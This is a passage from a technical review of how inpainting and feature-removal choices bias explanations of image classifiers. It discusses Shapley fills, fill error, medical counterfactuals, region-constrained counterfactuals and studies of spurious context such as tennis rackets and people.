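Frye and colleagues also ran a test in which the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 artificial records of 20 numbers each. In 99% of the records, the numbers were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the other 1%, the first five were close to one of these values and the remaining fifteen were close to the other. The researchers trained a detector that identified these odd records without error. The first five numbers make these records odd, so they should get the highest Shapley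 values. With marginal fills, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test even when the records had very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional fills produced far fewer errors.

The marginal fills failed because mixing two records often creates an odd one, and the detector responded to that oddness. This case is especially hard for them because the detector is designed to find numbers that don't belong together. But photographs may not be much easier, since a pasted patch can break edges, lighting and perspective at once, and an image classifier may also react to those breaks.

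### Explanations that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, who work on text classifiers, think that the usual complaint about off-distribution inputs needs a better argument. If the question is why this particular model's score fell, there is no mystery: somebody replaced some features, and this is how the model responds to the replacement. (The reply that a classifier is simply a function on pixels makes the same point.)

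Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data to treat as evidence, but on inputs unlike any in the data, the output depends largely on other things, such as the random numbers training started with and the settings the designer chose. They give the example of a model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. A removal method replaces the word with a special "masked" token and subtracts the resulting score from the original score. The training data never contained this token, so the model cannot have learned from them how to score it, yet every explanation uses that score.

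The sky and sea collection has the same problem if we replace the stipulated rule with a trained network. The network could learn to classify every image in the collection correctly by using the sky, the sea or both. Its output for a red sky over a blue sea would depend on how training went, and a second network with a different random start might get the opposite marginal explanation. On Hase and colleagues' view, this makes the explanation misleading. However, the two networks do differ, and anyone who might use one on a photo of a red sky over a blue sea has reason to care which one they have.

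Their remedy is to include incomplete texts in training. For each text in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps between 5% and 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets and made the models much more robust to having words removed. It helped far more than choosing a better replacement for the missing words. Unlike training a separate network for the test, it also lets people explain the same model they use.

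But Covert and colleagues prove that a model trained this way gives the conditional average if it learns the task perfectly and the choice of missing features doesn't depend on the data. Such a model would output 1 for a blue sea with the sky missing, so the sky's removal effect would again be 0.

### What the model computes and what a region reveals

Covert and colleagues give a more general defence of conditional fills. They interpret the score of a partly hidden image as an estimate of the probability of the class given only the visible part. They prove that taking the conditional average is the only way of removing features that keeps these estimates consistent with the model's scores for complete images, the data distribution and the laws of probability. In the example, the classifier outputs 1 for every photograph with a blue sea, so the estimate for a blue sea alone must be 1. The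 marginal answer of 0.5 would be right only if the colours of the sky and the sea were independent.

A flat grey patch gives consistent estimates only if the masked pixels are always grey. Blurring doesn't count as removal under Covert and colleagues' definition, because the blurred region still depends on the original pixels.

The proof is convincing if one accepts its premise, but someone who wants to know which inputs the classifier uses is not asking for an estimate from partial information. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that conditional fills can make a feature look important when the model doesn't use it, and that methods based on intervention may be better for people who want to understand the mechanism.

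The dispute mixes two questions. The first is which regions would change the model's output if they alone changed. The second is how much someone learns about the output from seeing a region. Conditional fills can answer only the second, even with a perfect inpainter and unlimited samples, because they use the model's outputs only on realistic images, and two models can give the same outputs on all of those images while using different regions.

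An experiment by Frye and colleagues illustrates how closely conditional values follow the data. They used survey answers about ten drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten answers. The average gain in accuracy from adding an answer matched that answer's conditional Shapley value for a single model that used all ten, so the conditional values showed which answers were most predictive of LSD use.

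An inpainter may not be the best tool for estimating the conditional average. Frye and colleagues compared two ways of estimating it on handwritten digits. A generative model that filled in the missing pixels had a mean squared error of 0.0257, while a surrogate that learned the classifier's scores directly had an error of 0.0121 and needed about a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

Marginal fills are meant to show what the model computes, but they are only as good as the model's response to unnatural images. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option. Like Janzing and colleagues, it calls for setting values instead of observing them, but it sets them in the real world, so anything that depends on them changes too. Suppose the sea is blue or red because it reflects the sky. Changing the sky's color then changes the sea's, but dyeing the sea doesn't change the sky. The table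 gives the resulting Shapley values for two classifiers, with the sky's value first.

| Method | Classifier that uses the sky | Classifier that uses the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Causal, if the sea reflects the sky | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

In the bottom right cell, the sky gets credit because it affects the output through the sea. This is close to removing an object from a scene along with its shadow. The drawback is that somebody has to know the causal links. If the setting sun colours the sky and the sea separately, changing one does not change the other, and the causal values equal the marginal ones. The choice between the two older options is also still under discussion: the subtitle of *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) is "Conditional vs. Marginal".

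A conditional fill is a poor default for testing whether a classifier relies on an object when the rest of the picture reveals what the object was, as with the woman whose dog is still at chest height. A random patch from another photograph avoids that problem but usually looks wrong. The test needs an image that looks normal but shows something else in the object's region, and someone has to choose what that should be.

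### Healthy tissue as the reference group

For medical scans, the fill can often be drawn from images of healthy tissue. Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, wanted to find the part of a mammogram that makes a classifier report a mass. They argue that a neutral fill must by definition show healthy tissue, whereas noise and blur can look like signs of disease. An ordinary conditional fill could also rebuild the mass from a visible rim, as LaMa did with the rose hips.

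Lenis and colleagues therefore trained their inpainter only on healthy scans. The inpainter uses partial convolutions, which work from the visible pixels alone, so the fill follows the texture around it. They then trained a second network with a deletion objective. It marks a small, connected region where substituting healthy tissue lowers the classifier's score below the threshold for reporting a mass. This network needs no new search for each scan and produces 75 maps per second on one graphics card.

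To check the fills, they measured the classifier's AUC on 334 scans with masses and 778 healthy ones. AUC is the probability that a random scan with a mass scores higher than a random healthy scan. It was 0.89 for the original scans, stayed at 0.89 when they refilled parts of the healthy scans, and fell to 0.86 when they refilled diseased tissue. *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020), which uses a similar inpainter on mammograms, reports corresponding AUCs of 0.89, 0.88 and 0.83.

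Refilling healthy scans is a useful control that street scenes rarely allow. It replaces healthy tissue with healthy tissue, so any change in the score must come from the fill itself. The AUC barely changed, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so individual scores could have shifted without affecting it.

The fall to 0.86 is surprisingly small. If the fills had removed every mass completely and the classifier had used nothing else, it could not have told the two groups apart, and the AUC would have dropped to about 0.5. Either the fills left parts of the masses in place, or the classifier also uses other evidence. That evidence could be medical, such as changes in the tissue around a mass. It could also be an accident of the data, because the scans with masses came from a curated edition of the image collection and the healthy ones from the original, and the two editions may have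 been processed differently.

The resulting maps located 45% of the masses, compared with at most 30% for two gradient-based methods. Lenis and colleagues did not test their own method with a blur or grey fill, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the healthy fill.

Newer work often changes the whole scan instead of a masked region. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) uses a GAN to generate a counterpart of the scan from the other class and takes the difference between the two images as the map. Its tests include tuberculosis and brain tumour scans. Without a mask, the edit can include changes outside the lesion. The map shows what the generator changed, but one still has to run a classifier on both images to learn which changes affect its output. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) goes in the opposite direction, from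 "healthy" to "diseased", and uses only the classifier to work out what has to change. The resulting images are meant to help clinicians understand how a model fails. The reference here is whatever the classifier treats as diseased, which may differ from what a doctor would.

In a breast scan, healthy tissue is a natural reference for the fill because diagnosis already involves comparison with health. The fill changes only the condition of the breast, which stays in the image, and hospitals have many healthy scans for training an inpainting model. Telling a radiologist that the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.2 if this area were healthy makes the comparison clear. The fill is still a guess, though, and a mass can distort tissue outside the mask, which the fill leaves unchanged.

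A street has no single normal state, so the space left by removing a parked van from a photograph could reasonably contain bare asphalt, a bicycle or another van. Suppose the classifier's "parking meter" score is 0.8 for the original photograph, 0.5 with bare asphalt in the van's place and 0.8 with another van. The effect of removing the van is then 0.3 or 0, depending on the fill. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of an empty kerb has to specify one, because a good inpainter may well put another van in the gap if the street is lined with parked vehicles.

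## How the fill changes the classifier's output

The parked van has a removal effect of 0.3 with bare asphalt in its place and 0 with another van. If "removed" means taken away, at most one of these numbers is right. To find out which, one would need the true removal image, x*, taken after someone drove the van away. With x' for the filled image, the measured removal effect splits into two parts:

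s(x) − s(x') = [s(x) − s(x*)] + [s(x*) − s(x')]

Let s(x) be the classifier's score for a photograph x that contains a van. Let x* be the same scene without the van, and x' the photograph after an inpainter has filled in the van's place. The measured effect of removing the van, s(x) − s(x'), is the sum of the true effect, s(x) − s(x*), and the fill error, s(x*) − s(x'). For example, suppose the van hides bare asphalt, and the score is 0.8 with the van and 0.5 without it. If the inpainter draws another van and the score stays at 0.8, the true effect is 0.3, the fill error is −0.3, and the measured effect is 0. For an ordinary photograph, x* is not available, so usually nobody can tell how much of the measured effect is fill error.

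A realistic fill reduces errors from strange-looking pixels, but it can still cause fill error. A second van, for example, can look perfectly real and cause a fill error of −0.3. Researchers sometimes assume that the error is negligible if the fill looks real. *What Do They See?* (2026), a study of driving models, uses an inpainting tool to remove the objects in each road scene one at a time. It argues that because the edited images are photorealistic, changes in a model's output come from removing the object and not from rendering artefacts.

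### Three fills for one gap

Suppose another street photograph has a "parking meter" score of 0.90, and an inpainter fills the van's place in three ways:

| Fill | Probability | Score | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare asphalt | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A bicycle | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A rubbish bin | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The bin lowers the score so much because the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, and most of the probability now goes to the bin. Drawing a single fill gives an effect of 0.10, 0.50 or 0.85, depending on the random seed. The average score is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.53, so the average effect is 0.37.

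If "absent" means unknown, 0.37 is the right answer, provided the probabilities are right. If it means taken away, 0.37 is wrong whatever stood behind the van, because none of the three backgrounds has that effect. Drawing more fills doesn't correct this error. The effects have a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the average of 1,000 fills has a sampling error of only about 0.01, but it is still 0.27, 0.13 or 0.48 away from the true effect, depending on which background was there.

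The average also doesn't distinguish this van from an object whose effect is 0.37 with every fill. The hidden background could change the conclusion for the van but hardly matters for the other object. Listing the effects, or reporting their spread alongside the average, lets readers tell the two cases apart.

The seal study has a similar problem with an average over photographs. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues write that in the 8 photographs where detections persisted after removal, the mean confidence was 0.108. This can't be right if the detector ignored detections with confidence below 0.40. The number fits an average over all 44 photographs, counting the 36 with no detection as zero. In that case the other 8 averaged about 0.59, not far below the mean of 0.696 before the removal. The detector was fairly confident in a few photographs and found nothing in the rest, but an average of 0.108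 makes it look slightly unsure in all of them.

The result also depends on whether one averages probabilities or log-odds. The log-odds of the three scores are 1.39, −0.41 and −2.94. Their weighted average is −0.02, which converts back to a score of 0.50, compared with 0.53 from averaging the probabilities. The gap is small here, but log-odds are sensitive to scores near 0 or 1. If the bin lowered the score to 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the average probability would fall only from 0.53 to 0.52, while the score from averaging log-odds would fall from 0.50 to 0.22. Researchers therefore need to report which average they used.

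Even the spread reflects only the fills that the inpainter generates. If this inpainter never generated bins, the average effect would be 0.25 and the spread would be narrower, so the result would look more certain. Nor can one simply take the probability of a bin directly from a diffusion model. *Visual Jenga* (2025), which uses inpainting to work out which objects in a scene depend on others, calls such likelihoods unreliable. Instead, it generates several fills for each object's gap and measures how much they differ. It removes the object with the most varied fills first, because the rest of the scene constrains that object least.

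A narrow spread may therefore mean only that the rest of the picture makes it clear what the object was, as in the picture of the woman holding a dog.

### Objects that come back and objects that were never there

When the inpainter puts the object back exactly as it was, x' equals x, and the fill error cancels the true effect completely. This failure is common in general-purpose inpainters, and *RORem* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to their training. Inpainters are trained to restore randomly covered parts of photographs. If the covered part was a cat, the correct answer in training was the cat, but removing the cat requires filling in the floor behind it.

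They tested inpainters on 500 photographs, with masks widened well beyond each object's edge. Five volunteers judged whether each removal had succeeded, considering whether the object was completely gone and whether the image looked good. The table shows the share of successful removals at two image sizes.

| Model | 512 × 512 pixels | 1024 × 1024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL inpainting | 15.8% | 20.4% |
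| LaMa | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| PowerPaint | 55.8% | 46.8% |
| RORem | 76.2% | 70.2% |

SDXL is a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and PowerPaint is another diffusion inpainter. RORem is SDXL retrained on pairs of images with and without an object, which supports the explanation about training. In separate tests, the success rate of the SDXL base model rose from 7.6% to 38.6% after retraining on about 60,000 existing pairs. The rest of the improvement came from pairs that the model generated and that human annotators, or a network trained on their judgements, had approved. The table also counts blurry fills and wrong objects as failures, so it doesn't show how often the removed object came back.

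The shape of the mask can also cause an inpainter to put an object back. According to *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025), earlier methods often rebuild the original object inside its outline or generate a new one that fits the outline. The paper proposes training the inpainter to give consistent results when the mask changes slightly.

In *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted objects in the fill that nothing in the visible picture supports. On a test set of 2,000 images, human judges found 274 cases (about 14%) with an early version of Stable Diffusion given the prompt "background", and 27 (about 1.4%) with FLUX.1-Fill, a newer model. A vision-language model judged the same fills more strictly and counted 675 and 72. The rates could be higher for object removal, because many of the masks in this test did not follow an object, and Wang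 and colleagues list leftover shadows and similar objects nearby among the causes of unwanted objects.

Guiding FLUX with a second network reduced the 27 cases to 5. The second network, a masked autoencoder, predicts the average of everything the gap might contain. This average is blurry, but it rarely includes an object that the surroundings don't imply. In the paper's analysis, the guidance multiplies the probability of each fill by exp(−λd²), where d is the fill's distance from the average prediction and λ is the strength of the guidance.

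The guidance makes cleaner pictures, but it also changes the measured effect. Suppose it multiplies the probability of asphalt by 1, of the bicycle by 0.5 and of the bin by 0.1. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the average score rises from 0.53 to 0.69 and the average effect falls from 0.37 to 0.21. If there really was a bin behind the van, the guidance has made the estimate of the effect worse.

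Retraining on approved removals may have a similar drawback. RORem's annotators could see whether a fill looked clean, but they could not know what was behind the object. A model trained on their choices will probably fill the gap left by a van with empty kerb rather than another van, even on streets lined with vans.

Automatic checks for unwanted objects have the same problem. *OmniPaint* (2025) introduced a score that penalises object-like shapes lying entirely inside the filled region. *PROVE* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for object removal, gives a case where this score fails. A doll covers part of a bicycle, and removing the doll reveals the seat. The score penalises the real seat as if the fill had invented it, and rates the true image of the scene without the doll below the unedited photograph.

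### Seams and altered pixels

Many diffusion inpainters compress the image, generate the fill in compressed form and decode the result, which slightly changes colours and fine detail throughout the image. The user can then paste the original pixels back outside the mask or leave the decoded image as it is.

Pasting the original pixels back around the fill creates a seam, because the fill's colours come from the decoder and the surrounding colours come from the camera. Wang and colleagues measured how much the brightness and colour steps along the mask's edge differed from those in the real photograph. On their 512-pixel images, the difference was 63.8 for Stable Diffusion and 46.3 for LaMa, which doesn't use such a decoder. Stable Diffusion had worse seams even though its images were more realistic as a set, with a Fréchet inception distance of 12.8 against LaMa's 15.4 (lower is better).

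Unless the fill is pasted into the original photograph, the pixels outside it change too. In the RORem tests, which measured pixel accuracy with PSNR, LaMa scored 33.1 and SDXL 26.0, meaning LaMa had roughly a fifth of SDXL's squared error. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to SDXL's compression, which degrades the unmasked regions. Editors that work from instructions can make larger changes. In examples from *Interaction-Consistent Object Removal via MLLM-Based Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Image 1 altered the look of a floor and wall while removing a person, and in another picture it added boxes to the floor and moved others. The classifier's score may then change because of pixels that nobody meant to edit.

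The fill can leave traces in the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear rule to the features of an Inception classifier to separate real images from inpainted ones, and used the rule's error rate as one of their measures. An error rate of 0.5 is chance. On 512-pixel images the error rate was 0.345 for Stable Diffusion and 0.353 for FLUX. On 1024-pixel images it was 0 for Stable Diffusion, meaning perfect separation, and 0.245 for FLUX.

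This shows that the fills left traces in the features, but not that the traces change the score. Some of the traces may be unwanted objects instead of seams. A classifier could represent a faint seam in its features and still give "parking meter" the same probability as before. Measuring the seams' effect on the score would require adding similar seams to a photograph without changing its content.

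### Shadows, reflections and glare

A leftover shadow, like any other trace of the object, usually makes the measured effect too small. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* excludes removals that leave traces, for example the red glare of a removed car's taillights. This is sensible, but the removals it keeps may come mostly from easy scenes, such as those in dull daylight.

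Recent removers differ in how they handle an object's shadows and reflections. According to *OSOR* (2026), which introduces a fast diffusion remover, AttentiveEraser removes objects but leaves shadows and reflections outside the mask. ObjectClear, OmniPaint and OmniEraser often remove those too, but sometimes leave residues, produce faulty edges or add unintended content. *Interaction-Consistent Object Removal via MLLM-Based Reasoning* shows an image from which Google's Nano Banana removed a person but not their reflection in the glass. In another example, rival methods failed to remove a rubbish bin together with its sign. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often each failure occurs.

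The usual scores are poor at detecting such failures. In *PROVE*, Li and colleagues point out that a shadow covers few pixels, so leaving it in place barely changes a score that compares whole images. When there is no real image of the scene without the object, researchers often compare only the pixels outside the mask with the original, so even a failed removal can get a nearly perfect score. Ekin and colleagues avoid this by grading shadows and reflections separately from the object, from 1 for an effect still clearly visible to 5 for one completely gone.

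*GeoRemover* (2025) supplies 100 photographs with hand-marked masks of objects and their shadows, and 100 with hand-marked masks of objects and their reflections. One could use the shadow masks to remove the object alone, then the object with its shadow. The difference between the classifier's two scores would show how much the shadow matters for that fill.

### What the inpainter has learned to expect

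An inpainter's fill also reflects its training data, including which things usually appear together. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) lists this as a possible confound in its removal experiments and repeats the experiments with a second inpainter. If an inpainter was trained on many more suburban streets than city streets, it may replace the van with a driveway, and the fill error will then include the classifier's response to driveways.

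In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski and colleagues raise a related objection to Stable Diffusion. It was trained on about 5 billion images, and an ImageNet classifier on about 1 million. Its fills may therefore look realistic to a person but contain things absent from the classifier's training data, which makes the image off-distribution for the classifier. To avoid this, they use a generator trained on the same data as the classifier.

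Training the generator on the same photographs as the classifier also has a drawback, because both can learn the same coincidences. If nearly every boat in the data is on water, the classifier may use water as evidence for "boat", and the generator will reliably put water around boats. When someone removes the water to measure its importance, the fill will put it back. Which problem is worse probably depends on the object.

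### Fills steered by the classifier

Sobieski and colleagues deliberately use an inpainter to produce a fill that changes the classifier's answer, whereas the fills discussed so far were wrong by accident. Given a region R and a target class y, their method, Region-Constrained Counterfactual Schrödinger Bridges (RCSB), looks for a realistic image that is identical to the original outside R and that the classifier labels y.

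The generator is an Image-to-Image Schrödinger Bridge. Most diffusion models start from pure noise, but this one learns to turn a photograph with a damaged region directly into a complete photograph. Its intermediate images look more like real ones, so the classifier gives more useful guidance on them. RCSB works as follows:

1. Choose the region. By default, integrated gradients produce an attribution map, and the method divides the image into small square cells and keeps those with the largest total attribution, up to a fraction a of the image.
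2. Replace part of the region's content with noise. In the main tests, the starting point is 60% noise and 40% original.
3. Let the generator predict the finished image, and run the classifier on the prediction.
4. Calculate how the unfinished image would have to change to raise the log-probability of the target class, smooth this gradient over the steps so far, and divide it by the size of the first one.
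5. Nudge the unfinished image in that direction and mix it with the prediction.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, 100 times in all.

The mixing formula gives the classifier less influence towards the end, partly to avoid adversarial changes, which are tiny patterns that change a network's output without changing what a person sees. Four steps each made the results more realistic: using the classifier's predictions on finished images, smoothing the gradient, rescaling it, and keeping some of the original. Together they lowered the Fréchet inception distance from 46.4 to 16.1 on one task.

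The main tests used a ResNet-50 and about 2,000 ImageNet photographs per task, all of which the network had classified correctly. The three tasks were to turn zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses), cheetahs into cougars, and Egyptian cats into Persian cats, each in both directions. Each table entry gives the share of photographs whose label changed to the target, with the Fréchet inception distance from the originals in brackets.

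| Region the fill could change | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important 10% of the image | 94.7% (8.0) | 100% (17.2) | 100% (23.0) |
| Most important 30% | 99.7% (13.0) | 100% (30.2) | 100% (41.1) |
| The animal's outline | 98.9% (32.8) | 99.4% (37.2) | 99.2% (52.0) |
| Random shape, 10–20% | 87.6% (6.7) | 96.6% (9.0) | 96.9% (12.4) |
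| Random shape, 20–30% | 92.2% (7.8) | 99.6% (11.6) | 99.3% (17.7) |

An earlier diffusion method, ACE, could reach 81%, 95% and 97%, but with distances of 67.7, 74.1 and 107.3. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that RCSB's low distances are partly due to the unchanged pixels. RCSB still does better on a second version of the measure, which compares edited images with the originals of other photographs.

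The results for the animal's outline are not very surprising, since a good classifier should change its answer when a zebra becomes a horse. With the random shapes, a suitable fill still changed the label in at least 87% of photographs. This is more surprising, because the shapes were not chosen for their importance to the classifier and often miss the pixels it relies on most. Even if we know the mask and every visible pixel, we therefore know very little about how low or high the score can go. The fill error can be large enough to change the answer even when the fill looks realistic.

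Sobieski and colleagues argue that fixing the region lets one reason causally about the model. In one of their examples, the classifier relabels a jay as a bulbul when only its head changes, and also when only its feathers change. The edited region must be responsible for the new label, because nothing else differs. But the classifier need not have relied on that region for the original label. The edit shows that adding bulbul-like feathers is enough for "bulbul", and the network could still have recognised the jay by its head. Sobieski and colleagues also note that there is no ground truth for checking such explanations.

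A steered fill also doesn't show what an ordinary inpainter would do. In the street example, the inpainter draws a rubbish bin only once in five attempts, but a search for a fill that lowers the "parking meter" score would return the bin every time and give an effect of 0.85. The same search could find a fill that comes up once in a million attempts. Measuring how often a typical fill changes the label requires filling the same regions without guidance from the classifier and counting how often the label changes.

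The saliency methods FIDO and MP2-G choose the mask according to how the resulting fill changes the classifier's score, although they don't steer the inpainter itself. They tend to select masks where the fill happens to help the objective, so errors in the fill may not average out.

### Photographs taken with and without the object

The most direct way to measure the fill error is to obtain the true removal image. For ObjectDrop, Winter and colleagues collected 2,500 pairs of photographs, each showing a scene before and after someone took out one object without moving the camera or anything else.

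Several later projects use similar pairs. RORD, which supplied some of RORem's training data, has about 3,000 short clips from a fixed camera, each with an image of the same place after the moving object had left. More than 2,500 of the clips show people. For *PROVE*, Li and colleagues filmed 80 pairs on a tripod, finishing both recordings of each pair within two minutes to keep the light and shadows the same. *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (2025), which introduced ObjectClear, combines photographed pairs with simulated ones and includes a test set with true removal images. According to the paper, the ObjectDrop pairs are not public.

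With such a pair, the calculation takes three runs of the classifier. Suppose the original scores 0.90, the photograph without the object scores 0.40 and the inpainted version scores 0.80. The measured effect is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, the true effect is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and the fill error is 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. The average fill error over a few hundred pairs would show whether the measured effects for a given inpainter and classifier tend to be too large or too small. The spread of the errors would show how far to trust a single measurement.

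These projects built their pairs to train removal models and score their output, but a good score doesn't guarantee a small fill error. In *PROVE*, Li and colleagues progressively blurred the filled region, and two common scores that need no reference image, ReMOVE and CFD, ended up higher than for the sharp version. Scores that compare the fill with the true removal image have a similar bias, and often improved when a diffusion model took fewer steps and produced worse pictures. Someone who selects an inpainter by these scores may get one that blurs. Conversely, shifting a filled-in brick wall by half a brick would greatly worsen its match with the true image but probably leave the classifier's "parking meter" score unchanged.

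The single true image is the right reference for measuring the fill error, because the true effect of removing an object depends on what was behind it. Li and colleagues consider it unfair to grade a remover against one true image, because many different fills are plausible for the same gap. That is a good objection if the aim is an attractive picture.

The two photographs in a pair may differ in more than the object, since a cloud can move or leaves can stir even within two minutes. One should also photograph an unchanged scene twice to see how much the score varies. People and bags are easy to move out of a scene, but a building can't be moved, and the woman can't leave the lawn without doing something with the dog. So fill errors measured on bags and pedestrians may be a poor guide to errors for larger objects or for objects that hold something else up.

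## Removing whole objects to test what a model relies on

With a single photograph, researchers usually can't tell how much of the effect of removing an object comes from the fill. But they often want to know what a model relies on in general, such as whether it can detect a tennis racket only when a person is also visible. To test this, they remove the people from many photographs that show both people and rackets, then combine the results. This cancels out only some of the errors caused by the fill.

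### What averaging cancels

Let t_i be the true effect of removing the object from photograph i, and e_i the fill error, so that the measured effect is t_i + e_i. Let b be the expected fill error for this kind of object, and r_i = e_i − b the part that varies at random between photographs. Then

average measured effect = average of t_i + b + average of r_i

If the r_i are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3/√n, which is 0.1 for 9 photographs and 0.01 for 900. The term b does not shrink as photographs are added. For example, if an inpainter tends to leave a faint outline of the object that makes the measured effect 0.1 too small on average, the average over 900 photographs will still be about 0.1 too small.

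The systematic part of the fill error can also differ between kinds of object. Suppose the error averages 0.02 for small objects and 0.15 for large ones, because the inpainter has to generate more of the scene. A model that relies equally on both will seem to rely 0.13 more on the large ones, and testing more photographs will only make this false difference look more certain.

Random errors from the fill cancel in an average only if each change keeps its sign. Many studies instead count how often the answer changes, or measure the size of the change regardless of direction. Suppose removing an object has no true effect, but the fill raises the score by 0.2 in half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. The average change is 0, but the average size of the change is 0.2. To interpret such measures, researchers need to know how large the result would be if no relevant object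 had been removed.

### Keyboards without monitors and roads without cars

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested a classifier that reports which of 80 kinds of object are present in a photograph from COCO. Suppose a photograph shows a keyboard and a monitor. If someone removes the monitor, the keyboard is still there, so the "keyboard" score should be higher than if someone removes the keyboard and leaves the monitor. In one of their examples, the score was 1.99 without the monitors and 4.67 without the keyboard. (These are raw scores, not probabilities.)

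For each kind of object in a photograph, one study removed the other objects one at a time and took the classifier's lowest score for the object that stayed. In 34% of cases, this score was lower than the one it gave after the object itself was removed. This happened in more than 90% of cases for computer mice, although the "mouse" classifier had an average precision of 0.88 (1 is perfect) on ordinary photographs. Zebras, elephants and giraffes, which look distinctive, caused few such errors.

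Taking the lowest score makes the figure sensitive to bad fills. A photograph with ten other objects gives ten chances for a fill to disturb the classifier, and the measure uses the lowest of the ten scores. When Shetty and colleagues used the average score instead, the figure fell from 34% to 24%. Neither measure distinguishes reliance on context from a failed removal. If part of the keyboard remains in the image, the "keyboard" score may stay high because that part is still visible.

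They also tested a segmentation network, which labels every pixel in an image of a street or room. For each class, they divided the area where the network's labels and the correct ones overlap by the total area that either covers. They then removed one object and counted how often this ratio changed by more than a set amount for the rest of the image. Removing a car affected "road" in 21% of cases and "sidewalk" in 22%. Removing a plant affected "pot" in 50% of cases, which they consider reasonable because an empty pot looks like a bin. Some removals improved the labels. For example, the network labelled other chairs and sofas better when an armchair was removed.

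Most pairs of classes showed little effect. Shetty and colleagues argue that inpainting artefacts therefore can't explain the larger effects, since artefacts would affect every pair. This rules out a disturbance common to all fills, but not one specific to removing cars. Removing a car often leaves its shadow on the road, and the inpainter may have to draw the kerb that the network uses to tell road from sidewalk.

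To check for artefacts, they flipped the car's mask horizontally and inpainted that area instead, leaving the car in place. The network's labels hardly changed. This is a good control, but they show it only in a few example pictures and give no figures for the whole dataset.

Their best evidence comes from unedited photographs. They retrained the network on images with objects removed, then compared it with the original network on photographs with and without cars. The table shows how much each network's predictions overlap with the correct labels, where 1 is perfect.

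| Network | Road, with car | Road, no car | Sidewalk, with car | Sidewalk, no car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Retrained | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The original network did much worse on photographs without cars, though some of this may be because streets without cars are harder to label for other reasons. Comparing the two networks avoids that problem, because both labelled the same 149 photographs without cars. Training on removals improved the results on those photographs and made little difference on photographs with cars, as one would expect if the original network had relied on cars.

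### Tennis rackets and grey boxes

In COCO, 99% of the photographs with a tennis racket also show a person. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, trained a ResNet-18 on COCO and removed the people from photographs that showed both a person and a tennis racket. The network's prediction for "tennis racket" changed in 63% of these photographs, although the racket was still there. Their method, SPIRE, repeats this test for many pairs of objects and retrains the network to rely less on the patterns that a user considers spurious.

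SPIRE removes the person by covering them with a grey rectangle, but leaves the racket visible. It can also inpaint the area inside the object's exact outline, but the main tests use the grey rectangle. To add an object, SPIRE pastes in one cut from another photograph.

Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object changed the model's answer for the other at least 40% of the time. One pair was ties and cats, which rarely appear together, so a cat counts as evidence against a tie. Shetty and colleagues' test would miss this because it detects only scores that are too low after a context object is removed. Another pair was toothbrushes and people. People appear in about 54% of all COCO photographs and about 54% of those with a toothbrush, so counting how often the two appear together would not have revealed the model's reliance on one to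 identify the other.

Grey patches can change a label by themselves, so Plumb and colleagues checked how often masking changed the model's answer across all the pairs they had tested. The average was only 10.0%, so a rate above 40% is unlikely to come from the grey alone. This argument is convincing for the list as a whole but weaker for people and rackets, because a tennis player usually fills more of the picture than the average object and stands right next to the racket. A fairer control would put a grey rectangle of the same size next to the racket without covering the player, though few photographs have room for one.

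In unedited photographs, the network detected 86.6% of rackets when people were present and 41.2% when they weren't. Photographs of rackets without people are rare, and where a group was too small, Plumb and colleagues added images from Google to bring it to at least 30. Rackets without people may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as lying in a bag. But that wouldn't explain the 63% from the edited photographs, and grey boxes can't have caused the gap in the unedited ones. Together, the two results make a good case that the network relies on people.

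During retraining, the fill can become a new cue. If the added training images all showed a racket and a grey box in place of a person, the network could learn that grey boxes mean rackets. SPIRE therefore adds an equal number of images in which the grey box covers the racket and the person remains. Across the 29 pairs, retraining this way reduced the difference in detection between photographs with and without the other object by 14.2% on average, so most of the reliance probably remained. In an early trial, retraining with grey boxes and with inpainting gave similar accuracies, 70.4% and 70.2%. Plumb and colleagues don't report whether inpainting would have found the same 29 pairs.

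### Seals on ice and on beaches

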